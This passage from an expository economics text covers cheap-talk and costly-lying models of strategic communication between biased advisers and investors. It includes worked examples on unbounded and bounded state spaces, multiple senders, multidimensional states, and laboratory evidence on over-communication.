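| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 5.00 | 0 | 0.2475 | 25 |

If the investor were certainly strategic and already knew x, the adviser would lose b², or 0.0025. When q is below one-half he loses more, because he has to name a figure that would be disastrous if she believed it. The equilibrium requires only that he thinks she might be naive, even if she is not.

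The constant inflation of b/q applies when the state space is the whole real line. A half-line has a lowest type, who is usually assumed to report what he would report if a strategic receiver already knew his type. He inflates by only b, and the inflation rises towards b/q in higher states.

### A cost of lying

In the third version every receiver is strategic, the states fill the half-line from 0 upwards, and a report of m in state x costs the sender k(m − x)². The constant k measures how much he minds lying, or how severely others punish him for it. His total loss is

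(x̂(m) − x − b)² + k(m − x)².

At a fully revealing equilibrium, the first-order condition becomes

k(m − x)m′(x) = b.

Write v for the inflation m − x. Since m′ = v′ + 1, the condition is a differential equation for v:

v′ = (b/k − v)/v.

The lowest type tells the truth, so v = 0 at x = 0. The receiver already takes the lowest possible action for him, and a lie would only add to his costs. The right-hand side is positive as long as v is below b/k, so inflation rises with the state, and it slows to a halt as v approaches b/k. The solution, in implicit form, is

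x = −v − (b/k) ln(1 − kv/b).

With b = 0.1 and k = 1, inflation approaches 0.1 quickly as x rises. It is 0.05 when x is 0.019, 0.09 when x is 0.14 and 0.099 when x is 0.36. An adviser who sees a project worth $140,000 reports $230,000, and almost every adviser who sees a more valuable project adds close to $100,000.

This rule satisfies the first-order condition, but a type might still prefer to copy someone far away. Suppose type x sends the report meant for type z. Using type z's own first-order condition, the derivative of type x's loss with respect to z simplifies to

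2(z − x)(1 + k·m′(z)).

This is negative when z is below x and positive when z is above it, so his loss is lowest at z = x.

The sender's burden does not disappear as lying becomes less costly, because lies must then be bigger to have the same deterrent effect. For b = 0.1 and a project of $1 million, the rule gives the following reports.

| k | Report, in millions of dollars | Cost of the lie |
|---|---|---|
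| 1 | 1.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 4.83 | 0.147 |
| 0.0001 | 45.1 | 0.194 |

As k goes to zero, the cost of the lie in state x approaches 2bx, which is 0.2 here. The sender gains 2b for each unit by which the receiver raises her estimate, so for his reports to separate types, their cost must rise by about the same amount per unit. This fully revealing equilibrium exists at every positive k, however small, but not in the cheap-talk game, where k is zero and reports cost nothing.

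### The direction in which the states must be open

None of these derivations uses the prior, because a strategic receiver who learns x exactly no longer needs it. The thickness of the tails is therefore irrelevant here, although it mattered a great deal for partitions. On the whole real line, with a lying cost, the sender can inflate every report by b/k even under a Cauchy prior, where a receiver who learned nothing would have no best action.

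In pure cheap talk with an exponential prior, infinitely many intervals were possible only if the bias pointed away from the unbounded end of the half-line. When exaggeration is costly, full revelation instead requires the state space to be unbounded in the direction of the bias, because the reports move that way. An adviser who wants too little would understate the state, and on a half-line that starts at zero, the lowest types would have no room to do so.

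An unbounded state space does not by itself guarantee full revelation. Kartik and colleagues compare their game with a cheap-talk game by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken (2003), in which the receiver does not know whether the sender is biased. That game has no fully revealing equilibrium even if the states are unbounded above. They also discuss a model by Blanes in which the state is normally distributed and the sender may be a person who always tells the truth. The higher the report, the less the receiver believes that it came from such a person. The sender's reports reveal the state only below some threshold, so the possibility of an honest sender does not have the same effect as the presence of naive receivers.

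### A ceiling on reports

Now let both the states and the reports stop at 1, again with b = 0.1 and k = 1. The separating rule would have the adviser add almost 0.1 to every figure, so it runs out of reports before it runs out of states. It reaches the top report at

x = 1 − (b/k)(1 − e^(−k/b)),

which is about 0.900. Full revelation is therefore impossible, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* proves that this holds for any k when truth is the cheapest report for every type.

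Separation has to stop even earlier than 0.900. Suppose that all types above 0.900 reported 1 and everyone below revealed himself. The investor would answer the top report with 0.95. An adviser just below 0.900, whose ideal is about 1, could then get 0.95 instead of 0.90 by adding almost nothing to his lie, and he would join the pool. More types follow until the last one to join is indifferent. If that type is t, and the state is uniformly distributed, the condition is

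b² − ((1 − t)/2 − b)² = k[(1 − t)² − v(t)²].

The left side is his gain from the investor's higher action, and the right side is the extra cost of the lie. The solution is t ≈ 0.862. Everyone with a type below 0.862 reveals it through an inflated report, and everyone above 0.862 reports 1, to which the investor responds with the action 0.931.

Her expected loss is about 0.0002, compared with 0.0308 in the best equilibrium under pure cheap talk with the same bias, which has two intervals. Delegation would give her a loss of 0.01, so a moderate cost of lying makes advice better than delegation, reversing the ranking for cheap talk under a uniform prior. Kartik's numerical results suggest that advice is better than delegation at every bias when k is at least 1/4.

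When the cost of lying is low enough, the pool at the top can include every type. Kartik assumes that there are many ways to make the same literal claim, so two senders can both say "the state is 1" in different words at the same cost. Within the pool, the choice of wording is cheap talk, and it sorts the types into intervals as in the original game. With b = 0.1 and k no greater than 0.0075, there is an equilibrium in which every adviser claims the maximum and the investor learns from the wording only whether x is above or below 0.30. This is the same partition as in the two-interval equilibrium of the original game. Very low lying costs therefore lead back to Crawford and Sobel's partitions when the state space has an upper bound, but still permit full revelation when it has none.

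Kartik (2004) showed in an early draft, *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, that a small cost of misreporting eliminates some of the cheap-talk partitions, provided the receiver attributes an unusually low report to the lowest type. The eliminated partitions are those that fail the "no incentive to separate" requirement, meaning that the lowest type would rather reveal himself. Babbling is one of them whenever the cheap-talk game has an informative equilibrium.

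A cost of lying also makes some communication possible at biases where cheap talk allows none. Under the uniform prior on [0, 1], some types reveal themselves whenever b is below k + 1/4, whereas cheap talk is informative only when b is below 1/4. As k grows, the cutoff t moves towards 1 and the inflation shrinks, so reports approach the truth.

Naive receivers have much the same effect on a bounded space. In the example with many investors, a sender who inflates by 0.50 has no high enough report available once x passes 0.50. Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani (2006) studied a single receiver who may be naive, with a uniform prior. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, they constructed an equilibrium in which low types separate and high types pool when the bias is large enough relative to the other parameters. Ying Chen (2011) added senders who always tell the truth.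 Her model has a single equilibrium in which higher types send higher messages, and it approaches Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium with the most intervals as honest senders and naive receivers become rare.

### Raising the ceiling

Far from the bottom of the range, the inflation is almost exactly b/k, so the width of the pool of types at the top hardly depends on the upper limit of the range. With b = 0.1 and k = 1, the pool is always about 0.138 wide. The next table compares the investor's losses when the state is uniform between 0 and L.

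| Ceiling L | Share of states in the pool | Investor's loss with lying costs | Investor's loss in the best cheap-talk equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 0.0002 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.00002 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.14% | 0.000002 | 3.33 |

Kartik and colleagues point out that, in general, the pooled interval becomes negligible relative to the state space as the space grows. An unbounded space is therefore a good approximation to a very large one here. When lies are costly, the investor's loss falls to zero as the range widens, instead of growing without limit.

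The ceiling prevents full revelation by limiting the reports rather than the states. Suppose that x cannot exceed 1 but the adviser may report any figure up to 1.1, at the usual cost. The adviser can then follow the separating rule, since no type inflates by more than 0.1, and the investor learns x exactly. She knows that a report of 1.08 cannot be literally true, but she can still infer x from it. With naive receivers, the higher limit helps only if they will believe a figure above the true maximum.

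### Less informative equilibria

Kartik and colleagues say that they cannot solve for all the equilibria of their games, but that some equilibria without full revelation exist, at least in special cases. Ottaviani and Squintani showed that partitions like Crawford and Sobel's can still occur in equilibrium if naive receivers are rare enough. These equilibria depend on somewhat implausible beliefs about reports that nobody sends. Kartik and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that a standard restriction on such beliefs would leave only the fully revealing equilibria.

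The sender may well prefer a partition to full revelation. With an exponential prior of mean 1 and b = 0.1, pure cheap talk allows at most four intervals, and his expected loss with four is 0.202. If lying has a cost but k is close to zero, his expected loss under full revelation is about b² + 2b, or 0.21. If he instead faces one receiver who is naive with probability q = 0.01, the rule x + b/q gives him an expected loss of 0.99. A strategic receiver prefers full revelation in every case, since her loss is then zero instead of 0.192. Under pure cheap talk the two players ranked the equilibria in the same way, but here their rankings can differ, so their common interest no longer justifies selecting the most informative equilibrium.

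### Credulous receivers and honest senders in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people believe inflated claims and whether they mind making them. The best-known test is in Cai and Wang's 2006 article. The figures below come from its 2003 working-paper version, *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*.

The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely. The sender chose one of these numbers, or a set of them from which a computer drew one at random, and the receiver saw only the resulting number. She then chose an action from 1 to 9. She earned most if her action matched the state, while the sender earned most if her action exceeded the state by his bias, which was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. Both knew the bias. The subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, played for money over 20 to 31 rounds and never met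 the same partner twice. The main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 participants.

The table shows correlations, with the prediction of the most informative equilibrium first and the observed value second.

| Bias | State and message | Message and action | State and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
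| 4 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.21 |

Except at the smallest bias, the correlations in the first two columns are higher than any equilibrium allows. Economists call this over-communication. Over-communication did not always improve decisions. At biases of 1.2 and 2, the actions tracked the states slightly less well than in equilibrium because many receivers misread the messages.

At a bias of 4, where babbling is the only equilibrium in theory, the messages were inflated but still informative. When the state was below 9, the number the receiver saw was too high in 78% of cases, correct in 16% and too low in 6%. More than half of all messages were 9. When the message was 9, the state averaged about 6.0 and the receivers' actions averaged 6.6, so receivers discounted the message heavily but not quite enough.

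Cai and Wang also classified the 32 people who played 31 rounds at this bias. Only two consistently told the truth as senders, and three consistently believed the messages as receivers. Eight senders named the action they wanted, or 9 if that action was above 9, which is the best reply to a receiver who believes the message. Ten always said 9. Eleven receivers ignored the messages and chose 5, and others discounted them in various ways. About a quarter of the senders and a fifth of the receivers fitted no type.

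Such habits lowered players' payoffs. A receiver who believed every message that senders actually sent would have earned about 58 points a round, compared with 72 for ignoring them all and 77 for the best possible reply. A sender who always told the truth could expect 23 points, while the best strategy earned 50. Yet the over-communication showed no sign of disappearing over the 31 rounds.

These results support the assumption that some receivers are credulous. So does an earlier experiment in a market for assets of unknown quality, which Andreas Blume, Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim (2017) describe in their survey. Buyers often believed sellers' optimistic statements and overpaid. In another experiment from the survey, with three states, many receivers kept following the sender's recommendations even when a recommendation revealed that they should do something else.

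The evidence for a cost of lying is weaker. A sender may tell the truth because he dislikes lying, or because he expects the receiver to discount his words in a way that makes the truth his best choice. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, used team decisions in an experiment to separate these explanations. They found that the vast majority of truthful messages in strategic play were also best responses to the senders' beliefs. Over-communication by itself is therefore poor evidence that k is positive. Other experiments that Kartik cites suggest an intrinsic aversion to lying, but they do not establish how it grows with the size of the lie, which the fully revealing equilibrium depends on.

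Over-communication is a robust finding. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated a five-state version of the experiment with Taiwanese subjects and added a simpler three-state version. Messages again revealed more than equilibrium allows, although play was closer to equilibrium with three states. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, review 25 years of such work and find support for the theory's prediction that communication declines as preferences diverge, but little or none for its predictions about messages and actions.

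These experiments have only three to five states, so they cannot test what happens when reports can go far above the true state. If three of 32 receivers were believers, q would be about 0.09, and at a bias of 4 the rule x + b/q would require senders to inflate every report by about 43, on a scale that ends at 9. In Cai and Wang's data, the average inflation was 4.3 in state 1, 2.5 in state 5 and 0.9 in state 7, where the sender could exaggerate by at most 2. The crowding of reports at 9 fits the theory of pooling under a ceiling, but it would also arise if senders asked for as much as they could.

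A better test would use a scale that is long compared with b/q, say from 0 to 1,000 with a bias of 4. If the theory is right, senders in the middle of the scale should add roughly the same amount to every state, and experienced receivers should learn to subtract it. The nearest existing experiment is Minozzi and Woon (2016), *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, which had many states and messages, but also two competing senders whose preferences were private. The senders consistently exaggerated. Their exaggeration grew over time instead of settling at a level that receivers could subtract, and communication broke down.

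## Several senders, or several dimensions

One biased sender cannot reveal the state exactly through cheap talk, but two senders who both know the state can, because the receiver can compare their reports. If one sender lies, the other's report contradicts him. Each sender therefore tells the truth if the receiver responds to a contradiction with an action he likes no better than the one that follows the truth. The bound on the states matters because it limits which actions the receiver can take in response.

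### Two reports about one number

Suppose two advisers both know x and report to the investor simultaneously. Battaglini (1999), in a working version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that if any equilibrium reveals every state, there is also one in which both advisers report x, so we can look only for equilibria of that kind. If the two reports agree, the investor acts on them. If the first adviser reports s₁ and the second reports a different number, s₂, either the state is s₂ and the first lied, or it is s₁ and the second did. The investor can't tell which, so her action has to make both lies unprofitable.

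An adviser with an upward bias b gains from a lie if it leads to an investment strictly between x and x + 2b, since those amounts are less than b from his ideal. If he has a downward bias of size b, he gains from any investment strictly between x − 2b and x.

When both advisers have an upward bias, the investor can act on the lower report. If only one adviser lies, the other report is the true state, so the lie can only lower her action or leave it unchanged, and the liar gains nothing. When both biases are downward, she acts on the higher report. This works on any state space and for biases of any size. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, trace the observation to Vijay Krishna and John Morgan.

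The advisers must report simultaneously, however. If the first adviser spoke publicly and added a little to x, the second would repeat the inflated figure, because he wants a higher investment too. Battaglini points out that the two could also agree in advance to inflate their reports.

Now suppose the advisers disagree about the direction. A bold adviser wants x + b₁ and a cautious one wants x − b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are both positive. When the bold adviser reports s₁ and the cautious one s₂, the investor must avoid two ranges:

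- between s₂ and s₂ + 2b₁, where the bold adviser would gain if the state were s₂;
- between s₁ − 2b₂ and s₁, where the cautious adviser would gain if the state were s₁.

If the bold adviser's report is the lower one, the ranges do not overlap and any investment between the two reports is safe. The difficult case is the natural one, in which the bold adviser's report is higher. On an interval from 0 to L, investing 0 is then safe if s₁ is at least 2b₂, and investing L is safe if s₂ is at most L − 2b₁. Both fail only if

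L − 2b₁ < s₂ < s₁ < 2b₂,

and the two ranges then cover the whole interval, so nothing else is safe either. Such a pair of reports exists exactly when L is less than 2(b₁ + b₂). Full revelation is therefore possible if and only if

2(b₁ + b₂) ≤ L.

Battaglini proves the same condition for states between −W and W, where it reads b₁ + b₂ ≤ W. (The two agree because L = 2W. Battaglini's biases carry the opposite sign.)

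With x between 0 and 1, a single adviser with a bias of 0.25 can tell the investor nothing if her prior is uniform, but two advisers with opposite biases of 0.25 can reveal x fully. Now suppose the biases are 0.3, and the bold adviser reports 0.51 while the cautious one reports 0.50. If the bold adviser lied, he gains from any investment between 0.50 and 1.10, and if the cautious one lied, he gains from any between −0.09 and 0.51. Every investment from 0 to 1 would therefore reward at least one of these lies. If projects could be as large as $1.2 million, the investor could respond by investing that amount, and full revelation would be possible again.

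A safe action always exists on the whole line, because the receiver can choose an action as high or low as she needs. A half-line is also enough, whichever way it extends. With one sender, by contrast, an unbounded end helps only if the sender's bias points away from it.

### What the investor has to believe

The investor cannot commit to a punishment, so she will carry one out only if her beliefs make it her best action. In equilibrium the advisers never contradict each other, so Bayes' rule does not restrict her beliefs if they do. She may conclude that both lied and that x equals the punishing action. But she cannot believe in a state outside the state space, so she can never threaten to invest more than L. If she could commit in advance, this limit would disappear.

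The prior plays no part in any of this, so it does not matter how thick its tails are.

The beliefs can be very odd. Suppose both biases are 0.05, and the bold adviser reports 0.52 while the cautious one reports 0.50. In one of Battaglini's equilibria, converted to this range, the investor concludes that x is 0 and invests nothing. Even the safe responses closest to the reports are 0.42 and 0.60. However close the two reports are, she may have to choose an amount almost $100,000 away from both. When the biases point the same way, she can instead act on the less favoured report.

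### Two advisers and two issues

Oppositely biased senders are easier to learn from when the decision has several dimensions. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) finds that with more than one dimension and more than one sender, full revelation is generically possible, however large the conflict of interest.

Let the state be a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and let each player's loss be the squared distance between the action and their ideal point. A sender's bias is then an arrow from the receiver's ideal point to his own. The receiver chooses her questions so that each sender can move her action only along a line at right angles to his bias. The true state is the point on that line nearest to his ideal. If he moves the action a distance d away from the true state, his loss is the squared length of his bias plus d², by Pythagoras' theorem, so he does best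 to tell the truth.

For example, let the first sender's bias be (1, 0) and the second's (1, 1). The receiver asks the second sender for x₁ and the first for the sum x₁ + x₂, then subtracts to find x₂. If the state is (3, 5), the second sender reports 3 and the first reports 8. If the first sender reported 9 instead, the action would be (3, 6). His ideal is (4, 5), so his loss would rise from 1 to 2. If the second sender reported 4 instead, the action would be (4, 4). His ideal is (4, 6), so his loss would rise from 2 to 4.

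The length of the senders' bias vectors doesn't matter. The construction fails only if the vectors are parallel, because the receiver could then trust both senders about the same thing and neither about the rest.

Battaglini's equilibrium also needs no punishments, because any two numbers the senders report correspond to some point of the plane and so cannot contradict each other. A small mistake by one sender moves the action only slightly. Battaglini adds that with quadratic losses the two senders cannot gain by colluding. All this relies on the state space being the whole plane. If some points are missing, one sender's false report can combine with the other's honest report to describe an impossible state.

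### When the plane has edges

*Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) illustrates the problem with a budget. A policymaker divides a fixed sum between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education than she does, and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. If negative spending were possible, she could let the right-wing analyst's report settle education and the left-wing analyst's report settle the military, and give healthcare the rest. But suppose the budget is 10 and the best division is 6 for education, 3 for the military and 1 for healthcare. If the right-wing analyst says 8 for education and the left-wing analyst says 3 for the military, the reports add up to 11. The policymaker again has to decide what to believe after an impossible pair of reports.

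Their general condition extends the one for an interval. All the actions a sender prefers to the truth lie inside a ball centered on his ideal point, with the true state on its surface. Full revelation is possible if, for every pair of conflicting reports, the two senders' balls leave some part of the state space uncovered (or, if the space has gaps or dents, some part of its convex hull). In one dimension, the balls are the two ranges the investor had to avoid.

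Full revelation is therefore possible whenever the greatest distance between two states is at least twice the combined length of the biases, which means it is possible on every unbounded space. This assumes biases of constant size. Ambrus and Takahashi note that if the biases can vary with the state, one can stretch an open bounded space into an unbounded one without changing the game.

Whether full revelation is possible on a bounded state space depends on the shape of the space as well as its size. If the states fill a disc of radius 1 and the biases point in different directions, full revelation is possible only if neither bias is longer than 1. If the states fill a square and both senders want more in both dimensions, full revelation is possible for biases of any length, because the bottom left corner is the worst point for both senders and the receiver can choose it whenever their reports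 disagree. A disc has no corner that the receiver could use against biases in two different directions.

In general, full revelation on a closed, bounded state space is possible for biases of every size only if some state is the worst in both bias directions at once. On an interval, this condition holds when the biases point in the same direction and fails when they point in opposite directions. Ambrus and Takahashi conclude that boundedness matters more than the number of dimensions. Battaglini's one-dimensional case used a bounded interval or demanding requirements on beliefs, while his two-dimensional case used an unrestricted plane.

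They also consider equilibria in which a small disagreement between the reports may cause only a small change in the action. With this requirement, even small biases rule out full revelation on a bounded two-dimensional space with a smooth edge, unless they point in exactly the same direction. The problem arises near the edge, where the balls can cover every point close to both reports. But if the biases are not exactly opposite and the prior mean lies inside the space, with positive density around it, there is an equilibrium that meets the requirement and is better for the receiver than babbling, even when the biases are very large.

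Meyer and colleagues assume that the receiver knows only a cone of possible directions for each sender's bias, and that the biases may be arbitrarily large. Battaglini's construction then fails, because she needs the exact directions to choose her questions. They prove that if full revelation is possible on a convex space under these conditions, it is also possible with small punishments for small disagreements. On the square, when each sender may want more of either component or both, she can apply the rule for two upward-biased advisers to each component separately, taking the lower of the two reports.

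### Senders who may be mistaken

So far, a disagreement between the advisers has proved that at least one of them lied. If advisers sometimes make mistakes, their reports will sometimes differ even when both are honest, so the investor can no longer hold arbitrary beliefs after a disagreement.

Battaglini supposes that each sender usually sees the true state but, with a small probability ε, sees an unrelated random one. If the mistaken observations have the same distribution as the state, two conflicting reports are equally likely to be wrong, so the investor's best action is close to their average. A bold adviser who has seen 0.50 and wants 0.55 can report 0.60 and get almost exactly what he wants. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium for any positive ε. Lengthening the range does not help, because its ends do not enter the calculation. Battaglini also shows that if both biases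 are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium of any kind survives such mistakes in one dimension.

In *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, Ambrus and Lu (2013) reply that the receiver can still come as close to full revelation as she likes if the state space is large enough and mistakes are rare enough. Their method gives each sender half of a code. An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Almost Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multi-Sender Cheap Talk* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013), describes this method in detail.

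Suppose x, in millions of dollars, is uniform between 0 and 100. Divide the range into ten blocks of 10, and each block into ten cells of 1. The first adviser reports the position of the cell within its block, from 1 to 10. The second reports the number of the block plus the position minus 1, subtracting 10 if the result exceeds 10. If x is 34.2, it lies in the fifth cell of the fourth block, so the advisers report 5 and 8. Only one cell matches both reports, and the investor puts in 34.5, its midpoint.

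The investor learns almost nothing about the size of the project from either number alone, but a false number changes her investment a lot. If the first adviser says 4 instead of 5, she invests $43.5 million, and if he says 6, she invests $25.5 million. Any false report from the second adviser changes her investment by at least $10 million. Neither adviser gains from such a large change if his bias, in either direction, is at most $4 million. Her typical error is then about $0.29 million. With only one adviser, biased by $4 million, the best equilibrium would have four intervals and a typical error of about $11.5 million.

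All hundred pairs of numbers occur in equilibrium, so the receiver never sees a contradictory pair and the equilibrium doesn't need odd beliefs. Rare mistakes hardly change what she infers from each pair. As the range grows, the blocks can stay the same size while the cells become smaller. With a range of $10 billion, each $10 million block can contain a thousand cells, each only $10,000 wide.

The code works badly under another kind of noise, in which each adviser sees the state with a small error. Suppose one sees 34.99 and the other 35.01. These values fall in different cells, so the advisers report 5 and 9, and the investor invests 44.5. For this reason, Meyer and colleagues do not count these equilibria as robust.

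Ambrus and Lu have two remedies. In one, the first sender starts by announcing which of many possible partitions to use, chosen so that both senders' observations are sure to fall in the same cell. In the other, the senders report to an impartial mediator, who passes a recommendation to the receiver. If the state space is unbounded, mediation can let the receiver learn both observations exactly, however large the bound on their errors. A false report has some chance of being incompatible with the other sender's. The mediator can then randomise over recommendations so extreme that the liar's expected loss is infinite, which is impossible in a bounded space.

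### Equilibria that need no exact coordination

Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, imposes a stricter condition, that an equilibrium must remain nearly optimal for everyone under a broad class of small errors, including those that confuse the code. Apart from exceptional cases, the equilibria that meet this condition again divide the range into intervals. At each boundary only one sender changes his message, so two senders with slightly different observations never have to switch together.

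As in Crawford and Sobel's game, the sender who switches messages at a boundary must be indifferent there. Under a uniform prior, the next interval is therefore 4b₁ wider if the bold adviser switches and 4b₂ narrower if the cautious one does. The intervals no longer have to keep growing, but they cannot all be small. If both biases have size b, the wider of any two neighbouring intervals is longer than 4b. Full revelation is therefore impossible however long the range is, and adding more senders does not change this as long as their biases are bounded away from zero.

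*Monotonic Cheap Talk* (Lu 2018) obtains some of the same equilibria more simply. In these equilibria, higher states never lead to lower messages, and a higher message always raises the action. The most upward-biased sender is informative about low states, and the most downward-biased sender about high states. In the investment example with biases of 0.05 in each direction, the best equilibrium of this kind has five intervals, with boundaries at 0.04, 0.28, 0.72 and 0.96. The bold adviser distinguishes the states around the lower two boundaries, and the cautious adviser distinguishes those around the upper two. The investor's loss is 0.0094, compared with 0.0159 when she has only one adviser.

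Delegation still does better, with a loss of 0.0025. On a long range, it does better than all of Lu's coordination-free equilibria when the prior is uniform and both biases have size b. Two neighbouring intervals with an average width of m have widths m − 2b and m + 2b, so the average variance is (m² + 12b²)/12. Since m is at least 2b, the loss is at least about 4b²/3, whereas delegating to either adviser gives a loss of b². With Ambrus and Lu's near-full revelation, however, consulting two advisers would be better than delegating to one. The choice between consulting and delegating therefore depends on what kind of mistakes the advisers make.

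Laboratory evidence gives limited support to the more optimistic view. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested a game with several senders and dimensions in which full revelation is a robust equilibrium. Full revelation occurred in particular settings, but partial revelation was the norm and senders exaggerated.

A second sender can also fail to help the receiver when lying is costly. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, study a receiver who chooses between two actions and hears from either one biased sender or two with opposed biases. Each setting has many equilibria, so they apply the same restriction on beliefs to both. Under that restriction, the second sender improves the receiver's decisions if misreporting is costly enough for him. Otherwise, his own misreporting may hurt the receiver more than his discipline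 on the first sender helps her. A very sceptical receiver can learn almost everything from a single sender and may do better than with two.

### One sender who knows two things

Several dimensions change the result even when there is only one sender. Suppose an adviser knows the right positions in two assets, x₁ and x₂, which are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1. He wants the investor to hold b too much of the first asset but agrees with her about the second. If her positions are y₁ and y₂, his loss is

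(y₁ − x₁ − b)² + (y₂ − x₂)².

He can report x₂ exactly. The investor then sets y₂ = x₂ and leaves y₁ at zero, because x₂ tells her nothing about x₁. A false report would change only y₂, where he has no reason to deceive her. Each value of x₂ leads to a different action, so the actions form a continuum with no gaps. This is a simple case of the linear reporting rules that Sarıtaş and colleagues found for vector-valued states.

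We can see where the proof for one dimension stops working by repeating it with vectors. Let u and v be two actions in the same equilibrium, and let β be the adviser's bias, now an arrow. The types who induce u must not prefer v. Averaging this condition over those types, whose mean is u, shows that v must be at least as far from u + β as u is. The same holds with u and v exchanged, and together the two conditions give

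distance from u to v ≥ 2 × length of β × |cos φ|,

where φ is the angle between β and the line from u to v. On a single line the cosine is always 1 or −1, which gives the familiar minimum gap of 2|b|. At right angles to the bias the cosine is zero, and the gap disappears.

The adviser can also report an interval for x₁, as he could if it were the only unknown. With b = 1, learning x₂ reduces the investor's total loss from 2 to 1, and learning which of two intervals contains x₁ reduces it only to 0.926.

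None of this requires an unbounded state space. If x₁ and x₂ were independent and uniform on a square, the adviser could still report x₂ exactly. Independence matters much more. If the two positions had a correlation of 0.5, a higher report of x₂ would also lead the investor to buy more of the first asset. If she took the adviser at his word and b = 1, he would overstate x₂ by 0.4 on average. Ambrus and Takahashi cite Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin's 2007 result that, in a range of multidimensional games, even the most informative equilibrium with one sender approaches babbling as his bias grows.
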